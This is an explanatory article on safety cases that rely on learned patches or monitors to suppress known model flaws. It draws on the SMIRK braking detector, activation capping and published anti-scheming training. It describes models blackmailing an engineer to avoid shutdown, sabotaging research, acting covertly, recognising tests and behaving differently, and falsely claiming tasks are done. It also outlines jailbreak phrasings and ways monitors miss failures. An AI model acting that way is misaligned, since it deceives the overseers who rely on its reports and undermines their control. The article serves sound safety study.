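# Safety cases that rely on a learned patch or monitor to suppress a known model flaw

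## Safety cases, known flaws and learned fixes

A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, have recently begun to write them too. In some of these cases, the developer acknowledges that the model goes wrong in a particular way, but argues that people can still use it because a learned fix keeps the flaw from causing harm. The fix is either a change trained into the model or a learned detector that runs beside it.

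### What a safety case contains

The usual definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, a safety standard of the UK Ministry of Defence, and is repeated in the ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Under this definition, the argument and its evidence must amount to a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The claim applies only to that application and environment, so a case for a car on dry motorways does not cover the same car in snow. A case's operating conditions are the range of inputs, users and settings for which it claims safety.

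Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere, regulators mostly told manufacturers which design rules to follow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from that approach to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that following rules did not make anyone think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires the developer to do so, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

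The core of a safety case is a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim concerns an outcome. In an illustrative example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The evidence can include test results or reports from outside examiners. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, criticise a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. This omission matters because test results support a claim only under certain assumptions. For example, ten thousand refused requests suggest low risk only if they resemble the requests that hostile users will actually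 send.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. Most practitioners think they do work, but critics have long complained that they give false assurance.

### Inability and mitigation

One way to argue that an AI system is safe is to show that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument and set out its steps. A red team (people or programs that try to make a system fail before others do) lists the ways someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe. It then designs stand-in tasks for what the model would have to do in each case, and trains the model on them. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not cause the catastrophe either.

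A mitigation argument accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that something prevents it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, reserves this form of argument for models that already have dangerous capabilities. Here the red team attacks the safeguards, and the evidence is how much effort it took to get past them. Shah and colleagues add that developers can measure this effort, but that relating it to the overall risk needs more research.

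Clymer and colleagues draw a finer distinction. In a control argument, measures around the model stop the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, nothing stops the model from causing harm, but it reliably behaves as intended. A monitor belongs in a control argument. A patch usually belongs in a trustworthiness argument, because the model tends to keep the harmful ability after the patch and the developer is claiming that it behaves well. A control argument needs evidence from attacks on the barrier, while a trustworthiness argument needs a record of behaviour across many circumstances and a reason to expect that behaviour to continue after release.

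If a model has a known flaw, its developer cannot argue that the model is unable to cause the related harm, because someone has already seen it fail. Buhl and colleagues expect early AI safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to rest increasingly on safeguards or the model's own good behaviour, because models are becoming more capable. The developer of a model with a known flaw must already rely on safeguards or good behaviour, even if the model is not very capable.

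### Two flaws, with a patch and a monitor for each

A failure mode is a describable way in which a model goes wrong. It is known if the developer can say what it looks like and collect instances of it, even if the developer has no idea what causes it.

In some cars with automatic emergency braking, a camera feeds a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules. The car brakes hard when the network reports a pedestrian ahead, but the network occasionally reports one on an empty road. Braking for nobody might cause a rear-end collision, whereas a driver can still brake when the system misses someone, according to *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021). The false report is a hazard even though no part of the car has broken. The car industry treats such hazards separately from malfunctions, under a standard called Safety of the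 Intended Functionality. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) apply this standard to a simulated braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

The other example is a chat assistant that refuses a plain request for dangerous instructions but answers when the user rephrases it. Shah and colleagues describe several such phrasings, known as jailbreaks. A user might set up a role play, or put the request inside a mathematics problem whose solution requires the forbidden answer. Unlike the confusing images that a car encounters by accident, jailbreaks are found by people who keep searching until some phrasing works. The car standard doesn't cover deliberate attacks, but a safety case for the assistant has to focus on them.

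A patch is a learned change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or internal activity that makes the failure rarer. For the car, engineers might continue training on the images that produced phantom pedestrians. For the assistant, they might train on disguised requests paired with refusals. In both cases they keep the existing model and give it a modest amount of extra training aimed at the symptom, which differs from retraining only in degree.

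A monitor is a learned detector that watches the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and triggers a response, without changing the model itself. In the car, it might flag camera images unlike anything in the training data, as the one in Borg and colleagues' SMIRK braking system does. In the assistant, it might score each prompt and each draft answer for danger, roughly as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do.

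A monitor prevents harm only if the system acts on what the monitor detects. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) count this corrective action, or fallback, as part of the monitor's design and observe that most research concentrates on detection. A car can ignore the network's output and ask the driver to take over, which helps only if the driver is ready. For a chat assistant, Shah and colleagues mention ending the conversation, inserting text that steers the model towards refusal, and switching to a weaker model. The choice depends partly on how often the monitor will be wrong, since an honest user will mind a polite refusal less than having the conversation ended.

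Developers can combine a learned patch with a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions. The fallback is mild, since the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

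### Why a learned fix is hard to vouch for

Once the developer has conceded the flaw, the safety case depends on whether the patch or monitor works. In older engineering, relying on a safeguard was fairly comfortable because the safeguard was much simpler than the system it guarded. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that must not hit people. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses, a rule that a reviewer can check on paper.

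The same rule does not work for the car. A simple laser signal does not show whether an object is a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, or a moving vehicle, for which it should only slow slightly. Stopping for every object would be safe in a narrow sense but would make the car almost unusable. The safeguard therefore has to interpret the scene, so in practice engineers have to train it too.

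A learned patch or monitor brings back the weaknesses of the model it guards. An ordinary component has a written specification, but a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. That set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. The report concludes that learned perception "will never be perfect", and it concludes the same about detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can estimate such a detector's error rate only by assuming that the unfamiliar inputs they have collected resemble future ones. They cannot test that assumption before the system is in use.

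Knowing the flaw helps somewhat, because the developer can train on some known instances and hold others back for testing. By contrast, engineers who build a general novelty detector face a paradox that the National Academies describe: once they can collect novel inputs, they will want to train on them, and the inputs are then no longer novel. Even with a known flaw, the developer has only the instances that somebody happened to find, and a fix that handles them all may still fail on a version of the flaw that nobody has seen. Such failures are almost to be expected with jailbreaks.

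An imperfect model can still lower risk by monitoring another, provided that the failures it misses are not exactly the ones that matter. Shah and colleagues recommend combining several detection techniques because their failures are "somewhat decorrelated", and the same reasoning extends to a model and its monitor. How far the errors of the two models differ has to be measured. If both learned from the same data, there is reason to expect them to share blind spots. OpenAI's stated policy in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is to use several layers of protection so that less depends on any one of them. That eases the problem, but someone still has to show that the layers do not fail together.

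### Why developers suppress a flaw instead of removing it

Given all this, removing the flaw looks plainly better. Developers often have reasons not to, though the reasons are not equally good.

The cause of a known flaw is often unknown. A vision system may err because its training data had gaps, because people mislabelled some images, or because it relied on an irrelevant cue. The National Academies mention a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Each cause needs a different remedy, and it is hard to tell from a neural network which one applies. In language models, dangerous knowledge may remain whatever the developer adds on top. Shah and colleagues propose a demanding test for whether an ability has really been removed, which is that restoring it should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Whether any current "unlearning"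 method meets this test is disputed. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model*, reports Anthropic's warning that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

The flaw may also come from the same source as something useful. An assistant that refuses everything is harmless but useless, and suppressing a dangerous ability can damage legitimate uses of the same knowledge. Persistence, for example, lets a model finish long and difficult tasks but also gives it more chances to do things that nobody authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that when the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems spoke of "a trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Training away the persistence would make such a model much less useful.

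Developers could filter the offending material out of the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but they would have to sort every item into harmful and harmless, which Shah and colleagues call expensive and probably somewhat inaccurate. The National Academies treat this as an ordinary design decision, in which engineers compare the cost of more data with the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. Retraining also changes the system, so developers have to repeat much of the testing, and the new model may have flaws of its own.

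Cost deserves the most suspicion as a reason for suppressing a known flaw instead of removing it. Under the Ministry of Defence guidance, the developer must show that the risk is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. By that standard, a safety case that relies on a patch or monitor should explain why removing the flaw was not reasonably practicable, and avoiding a launch delay is a weak explanation. Recording the decision would also help answer an objection from Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished model at release and overlook the choices that shaped it.

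The alternatives are to retrain the model, withhold it or restrict its use. Withholding is the safest for the public but is often temporary. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would not release its Mythos model publicly because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, then released a version of it several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Developers can also retrain a model after withholding it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to further train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra.

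Restriction narrows the operating conditions so that the flaw matters less. Nair reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners before its public launch in July 2026. ASEMS lists what a project should settle before relying on such limits, including how to inform the people who need to know, how to enforce the limits, and whether they create hazards of their own. A machine that has to enforce its own limits may still face the original difficulty. A car that may brake by itself only in daylight and clear weather needs some way to recognise those conditions, and the National Academies warn that a learned detector will make errors too.

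## The argument from a known flaw to an acceptable risk

A developer who admits a flaw in a model has to show the reviewer that the remaining risk is acceptable. Splitting that argument into seven claims helps, because each claim needs its own evidence and can fail for its own reason. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a stated reason to think that a step in the safety case might not hold.

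| Claim | Usual evidence | Strongest defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The failure mode has a clear description and known limits | A hazard analysis and a collection of recorded failures | The description fits only the failures that someone happened to find |
| The patch or monitor has a stated requirement | A calculation from tolerable harm to necessary performance | The number comes from another system, or from what the component already achieves |
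| It meets the requirement on test data | Results on data that played no part in training | A good average hides a group of cases in which it fails |
| The test data represent the operating conditions | A comparison of the data with a list of those conditions | Real use includes things that nobody thought to list |
| The fallback is itself safe | Tests of the whole system, including the people in it | The person who should take over is not ready, or does not know |
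| The patch or monitor creates no new hazard | Results with and without it | Its false alarms block something that people rely on |
| It stays in place and switched on | Design records and checks during operation | Someone disables it, or a new version of the model fails in ways it cannot catch |

The requirement for a monitor has three parts: coverage, false alarm rate and reaction time. Coverage is the share of the model's actual failures that the monitor catches in time. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it intervenes. Coverage means little without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that intervened in every case would catch every failure. Reaction time matters more in a moving car than in a chat assistant, which can hold back a draft answer while the monitor checks it.

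For a patch, the requirement limits how often the failure may still occur and how much the model's ordinary performance may suffer. A patch has no separate fallback, so the trained behaviour, such as a refusal, takes that role and must be safe in the same way.

Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for weak evidence for another. For example, a monitor might catch 99.9% of jailbreaks in testing, but the test data could still be unrepresentative because the red team tried only role plays. Test results are also the easiest evidence to produce, because the developer needs only labelled data and a count. A reviewer may learn more by asking how the developer chose the requirement and what happens after the monitor raises an alert.

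### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case while developing a learned component. Each of its six stages ends with an argument template that engineers fill in with their own evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using the example of a network that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car.

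In the first stage, which sets the scope, engineers work out what the car needs from the component, whatever technology they end up using. They might start with how many stop signs per 1,000 miles the car could acceptably miss, judged against a careful human driver. They then allow for how many signs the car will pass, how many camera frames will show each sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. In the example, the network must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames. Engineers could derive a monitor's required coverage and false alarm rate in the same way.

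In the second stage, the engineers translate these requirements into terms they can use in training. The example uses mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false signs and position errors, and sets the minimum at 0.90. The network has to reach that score across a list of conditions such as rain, fog, glare and damaged signs. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number rarely captures safety. In their example, one network might reach 0.90 with few missed signs and many false ones, while another might reach it with many missed signs and few false ones. They therefore ask the engineers to show that the score guarantees each original requirement separately.

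The third stage deals with data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that do not appear on British roads. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The fourth stage covers training. Several candidate networks may meet the requirements, and the engineers record why they chose one, including how they weighed missed signs against false detections.

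The fifth stage is verification on data that the developers have not used. Paterson and colleagues want this data to be deliberately hard, with combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. A pass on this data is stronger evidence than a pass on ordinary images, but the failure rate no longer estimates how often the network will fail in ordinary driving. Engineers can sometimes also use mathematical proof, for example to show that fog below a certain density will not change the network's answer, but the proof covers only the images to which they add the fog.

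In the sixth stage, engineers put the network into the car. They have to show that the requirements still hold in the complete system and during use, and that the system detects erroneous inputs and outputs and responds acceptably. Most of the evidence about a monitor and its fallback belongs in this stage.

AMLAS covers much of the chain but has two gaps that matter for a known flaw. The hazard analysis happens before AMLAS begins, and the first stage only records the assumption that the analysis was correct. Also, no stage deals specifically with hazards that a safeguard creates. Paterson and colleagues say that they are mainly concerned with traditional networks such as image classifiers, not large language models.

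AMLAS covers the safety case for a single learned component, so engineers have to work out how to argue about a component together with the monitor that checks it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), from the British safety consultancy Adelard, includes a template for a system with a learned part and a safety monitor. Other templates cover changes to the system over time and defeaters, which are reasons for doubt that engineers write down beside the claims they affect.

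### SMIRK and its ghost detector

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, the simulated braking system introduced earlier, and published the whole safety case with the code and data. They believe this is the first complete use of the method by people who did not invent it. They deliberately chose easy operating conditions. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

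SMIRK brakes only after several checks. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it detects one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Hand-written rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes, the car brakes at full power.

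Participants in a hazard workshop judged that missing a pedestrian and braking for nobody, which the team calls "ghost braking", could each be fatal. They concluded that a driver could still brake for a missed pedestrian but would have no chance to counteract ghost braking. The second network, an out-of-distribution detector, is meant to prevent ghost braking.

In this failure mode, a ghost is an object in the car's path, such as an animal or a traffic cone, that the network mistakes for a pedestrian. The term doesn't cover radar noise. The simulator uses a plain sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder to represent everything that is not a person.

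The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK measures the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and rejects the image if it exceeds 0.004. The engineers chose this threshold so that the number of validation images rejected would roughly match the number of outliers among them. The threshold therefore depends on the share of outliers in the validation set, not on how the harm of ghost braking compares with the harm of failing to detect a person.

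At first the engineers gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. It showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a single odd shape made too little difference against the background. They now give it only the area around the supposed pedestrian, stretched to a standard shape. This works better for ghosts, but the autoencoder no longer receives the whole scene, where signs of leaving the operating conditions would appear.

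The autoencoder learned from images of only three simulated people: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. The engineers kept the other five figures for testing. Similarly, they used only the cylinder in the development data and kept the other shapes for testing. Showing the pedestrian network some cylinders as examples of non-pedestrians was essential for teaching it to tell people from shapes. This step resembles a patch, but it was not enough on its own.

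### What the tests found

The requirements apply to the pedestrian network and the detector together. They set no separate coverage figure or false alarm rate for the detector, and require only in general terms that it reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. Borg and colleagues adapted most of the numbers from earlier work on pedestrian detection rather than deriving them from an estimate of tolerable harm. They took the 93% accuracy threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked by experiment that it was workable for SMIRK.

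Engineers who had taken no part in developing the network ran the final tests. They used 208,884 images showing a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids. Borg and colleagues report results with and without the detector:

| Measure | Limit used in the test | Without detector | With detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
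| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

As intended, the detector cut SMIRK's rate of false detections from about twice the required limit to well below it, and no cube or pyramid got through. The remaining false detections were real people around whom the network had drawn an inaccurate box, and braking for them would be correct.

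The detector also raised the number of missed detections within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, almost eighteen times as many. SMIRK still passed because the 7% limit was very loose compared with what the pedestrian network could achieve alone. The detector could therefore discard thousands of correct detections without breaking a requirement.

Most of these false alarms involved one of the three people in the test, the road worker. The detector discarded 2,762 correct detections, and 2,546 of them (about 92%) were of men. The road worker is the only man in these images, so all of those were of him. This follows from how Borg and colleagues divided their data, although they do not discuss it. The detector rejected about 3.8% of the correct detections of the road worker and 0.02% of those of the woman. The likely reason is that he looked least like the three people the autoencoder was trained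 on, and an out-of-distribution detector rejects unfamiliar inputs.

A reviewer should look for this new hazard. The operating conditions explicitly include road workers, who spend more time on roads than most people. All the lost detections were within 50 metres, where there is less time to brake. The design may increase the hazard, because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". A person whom the detector rejects in one frame is treated as an anomaly for the rest of the approach, however clear the later frames are.

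Another problem is that the requirement in the last row of the table has two different limits. The written requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail, but the test report applies a limit of 3%. With the detector, 2.3% of sequences failed, which meets only the test report's limit. Without the detector, SMIRK would have met both. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system satisfies all its requirements, but a reviewer would need to know which limit they intended.

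Tests of the complete system gave better results. The team wrote 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, appeared at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity for all 25 pedestrians and avoided hitting 23 of them. It never braked for a shape. Repeating the scenarios with small random changes gave equally good results, and the slowest check took about 52 milliseconds, within the required 100. These results are reassuring about the road worker, who appeared in four of the scenarios, but so few runs could easily miss a fault that affects a few per cent of the images of one person.

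There is less evidence for the fallback. When the detector rejects an object, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the car to the driver. This is clearly the right response to a ghost. But if the detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the driver has less than four seconds to react, and SMIRK has no interface to warn the driver that it will not brake. This part of the argument depends on the hazard workshop's judgement that the driver can brake, since the simulations measured only what the car did.

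The team also switched the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away, because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range. They attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. An object that the detector has already rejected stays rejected, but the detector does not check one that first appears within 10 metres.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that little of this carries over to a real car. They say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in one, and that they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would change for a version built for the road. Their main worry about the data is objects that the detector might mistake for people. A camera on a real road sees an endless variety of things that are not people, whereas the simulator contains only what the team adds. They say it remains an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.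 This is the most serious limitation on the central claim about the detector, because there is evidence that it rejects plain solids but little evidence that it rejects animals or advertising boards.

They also gave every shape the same simple radar signature, and concede that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and accepted that this weakened the work. A company that deployed a real system could hardly do the same, because someone would have to take responsibility for the remaining risk.

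### The complaint from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that developers of large language models rely on the reputation of safety cases without using the methods that earned it. Researchers recommend safety cases for AI partly because nuclear power and aviation have used them for decades. If the AI versions share little more than a name with the originals, that history is no reason to trust them. As a comparison, they say that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that the lack of crashes among test aircraft is only part of the evidence. They criticize several AI safety cases on the same grounds, including one for misuse safeguards that a later section examines.

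The recommended practice starts with a list of hazards. The developer tries to eliminate each one or, if that is impossible, reduces its likelihood or severity. The harm the developer still expects is the residual risk. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Under British practice, the owner may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A hazard log records all this from the start of development until the system is retired.

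Their criticism is strongest on the part of the chain of claims that describes the failure. Much of the AI work considers only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who would decide. This matters in practice for a known flaw, because people often notice a flaw first in minor incidents, and a safety case that covered only catastrophes might leave the flaw out.

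They are also right that AI developers struggle to justify their requirements, but better practice alone would not solve this problem. Engineers in other industries can derive requirements from established standards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has no such standards. SMIRK's borrowed thresholds were a weak basis for a safety case, but its developers at least had earlier work to borrow from.

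Established practice gives definite guidance on the hazards that a fix can create. Feakins and colleagues consider a model that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human ratings to discourage harmful answers, then also teaches it to reason about safety rules before it replies. Training on human ratings can also make a model more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. In their account, the risk owner has to accept this side effect explicitly. If SMIRK's safety case had included such a step, someone would have had to accept or reject the extra missed detections of the road worker.

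Their treatment of test results is less convincing. They cite work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, which used the same kind of training to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the remaining scheming may fall under the residual risk that the developer accepts. But those percentages come from tests. Without evidence that the model behaves the same way in real use, a risk owner who accepted the 1% would not know how much risk they were accepting. In this example, they also don't say what rate of scheming would have been too high.

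Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work they criticise covers stages other than release. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute mention steps during development. Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development. This answers only part of the objection. A developer who sets out to show that a system is safe has a reason to favour reassuring evidence at every stage, so starting earlier would not remove the bias.

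SMIRK is a useful check on how much the established methods achieve, because Borg and colleagues followed them closely. They held a hazard workshop, formally inspected their requirements, kept separate data for verification and submitted the safety case to peer review, which none of the AI safety cases surveyed by Feakins and colleagues had undergone. The safety case still contains two different limits for the same requirement. It also takes a shortcut much like the one that Feakins and colleagues criticise in an AI template, because in its argument diagram the claim that the system rejects unfamiliar objects rests directly on the design of the detector and its surrounding checks. The established methods did produce a detailed public record. Borg and colleagues published results for each group of pedestrians, with and without the detector, so an outside reviewer can see that it mostly fails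 on the road worker.

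## Patches trained into the model

Language model developers suppress known flaws much as SMIRK's engineers did when they trained their pedestrian network on cylinders. The developers' task is harder to define, because the flaw is usually a kind of behaviour that can take many forms.

### How developers make a patch

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its Claude models.

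Training a patch starts with examples of the failure. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, in which an AI system has a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it.

Developers then train the model on the examples. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair each scenario with a good response, and training adjusts the weights to make that response more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. To penalise the failure, developers have the grader give it a low score. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it let them try many versions of the data quickly.

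After training, developers measure how often the failure still occurs in cases outside the training data, and check that the model has not lost other abilities. Kutasov and colleagues measured the average failure rate across three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

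The patch lowered the failure rate on the tests, but training on scenarios so close to them did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues then trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These are quite unlike the tests, where the model itself has to act. Training on them reduced the failure rate just as far with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the failure rate was 19%.

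Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the failure makes sense when the flaw is narrow, such as susceptibility to a particular jailbreak. They see blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem that direct training would not fix.

### Capping the model's internal activity

Developers can also change what happens inside a model while it runs, without changing its weights. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) intervene on these numbers to stop a model from leaving its usual role as a helpful assistant. In one of their conversations, a simulated user in distress talked about leaving the world behind, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed the idea.

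To find out how staying in role affects the model's activations, Lu and colleagues had it play 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. They averaged the activations for each character and then across characters, using only responses in which the model fully took on the part. They then subtracted this average from the average when the model answered as itself. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis.

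Their patch, activation capping, keeps the activations from moving too far from the assistant end of this axis. At each chosen layer it applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, τ is a threshold, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along the axis. Suppose v has length one and the threshold is 10. If the activations measure 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If they measure 7, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and brings the measurement back up to 10. Despite the name, the cap is a floor.

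Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded responses, roughly where the average ordinary response falls. They applied the rule at every token (a word or piece of a word) in eight of the 64 layers of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama.

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful character. The rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of them working. They also used the same jailbreaks and ability tests to choose the threshold and layers, which tends to inflate the measured benefit. They then replayed several long conversations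 with the cap in place. The capped Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

The threshold may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen's ordinary responses in 31 languages against the English threshold. Only the English responses were above it, so the cap would interfere with the model's normal behaviour in the other 30 languages, most strongly in those with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap, so its effect on answers in those languages is unknown. The English axis may transfer better than the threshold. In nine languages, pushing the model strongly towards the assistant end of the English axis reduced harmful answers about as much as using the language's own axis.

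A cap can help a safety case because the developer can switch it off to compare the same model with and without it, and because it leaves a response unchanged while the activations stay above the threshold. But it works only where the software running the model includes the extra step, whereas a change to the weights stays in place whatever software runs the model. Lu and colleagues say that using such a cap in a commercial product remains an open problem. They tested only openly available models, without step-by-step reasoning.

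### Training against scheming

Scheming is harder to patch than blackmail, because a model that secretly pursues its own goals would try to hide the flaw. The study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Feakins and colleagues cite is the most detailed attempt so far to patch scheming, and OpenAI describes it in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

The researchers could not measure secret goals directly, so they counted covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They then wrote the model a short specification that forbids covert actions and strategic deception, requires the model to report violations, and counts doubtful cases as violations. If the model cannot comply, it should refuse and tell someone.

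The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches the model to read the specification and reason about it before acting. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and included examples to stop the model from refusing ordinary requests.

The team tested the models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, with different methods and for different uses. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction in each.

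OpenAI also tried the training on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, including cases where the model claims to have finished a task that it has not. Deception in these conversations fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements use different methods, and says it does not fully understand why this improvement was so much smaller.

One possible reason is that the models could often tell they were being tested. They sometimes wrote this in their reasoning, or chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added similar ones. The anti-scheming training had made the models more aware of tests.

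A calculation with invented numbers shows why this weakens the evidence. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of cases it takes to be real and in 2% of cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20%, or 12.8%. If training does nothing except raise recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls to 3.8%, but the rate in real use is still 20%.

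Awareness alone could explain o3's improvement only if the model recognised at least 97% of the tests after training. Its rate in unrecognised tests must have been at least 13% before training. If that rate did not change, failing to recognise more than about 3% of the later tests would have pushed the total above 0.4%. So the training probably changed the model's behaviour, unless recognition was almost complete. But even if awareness explains only part of the improvement, 0.4% is too low an estimate for real use.

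The Decoder reports that in the covert actions that remained, models sometimes cited the specification correctly and acted covertly anyway, and sometimes misquoted it to justify what they did. In other cases, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning and then did something else. Much of the study depends on reading this reasoning, so a gap between reasoning and action makes its findings less certain.

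### Patches designed by automated researchers

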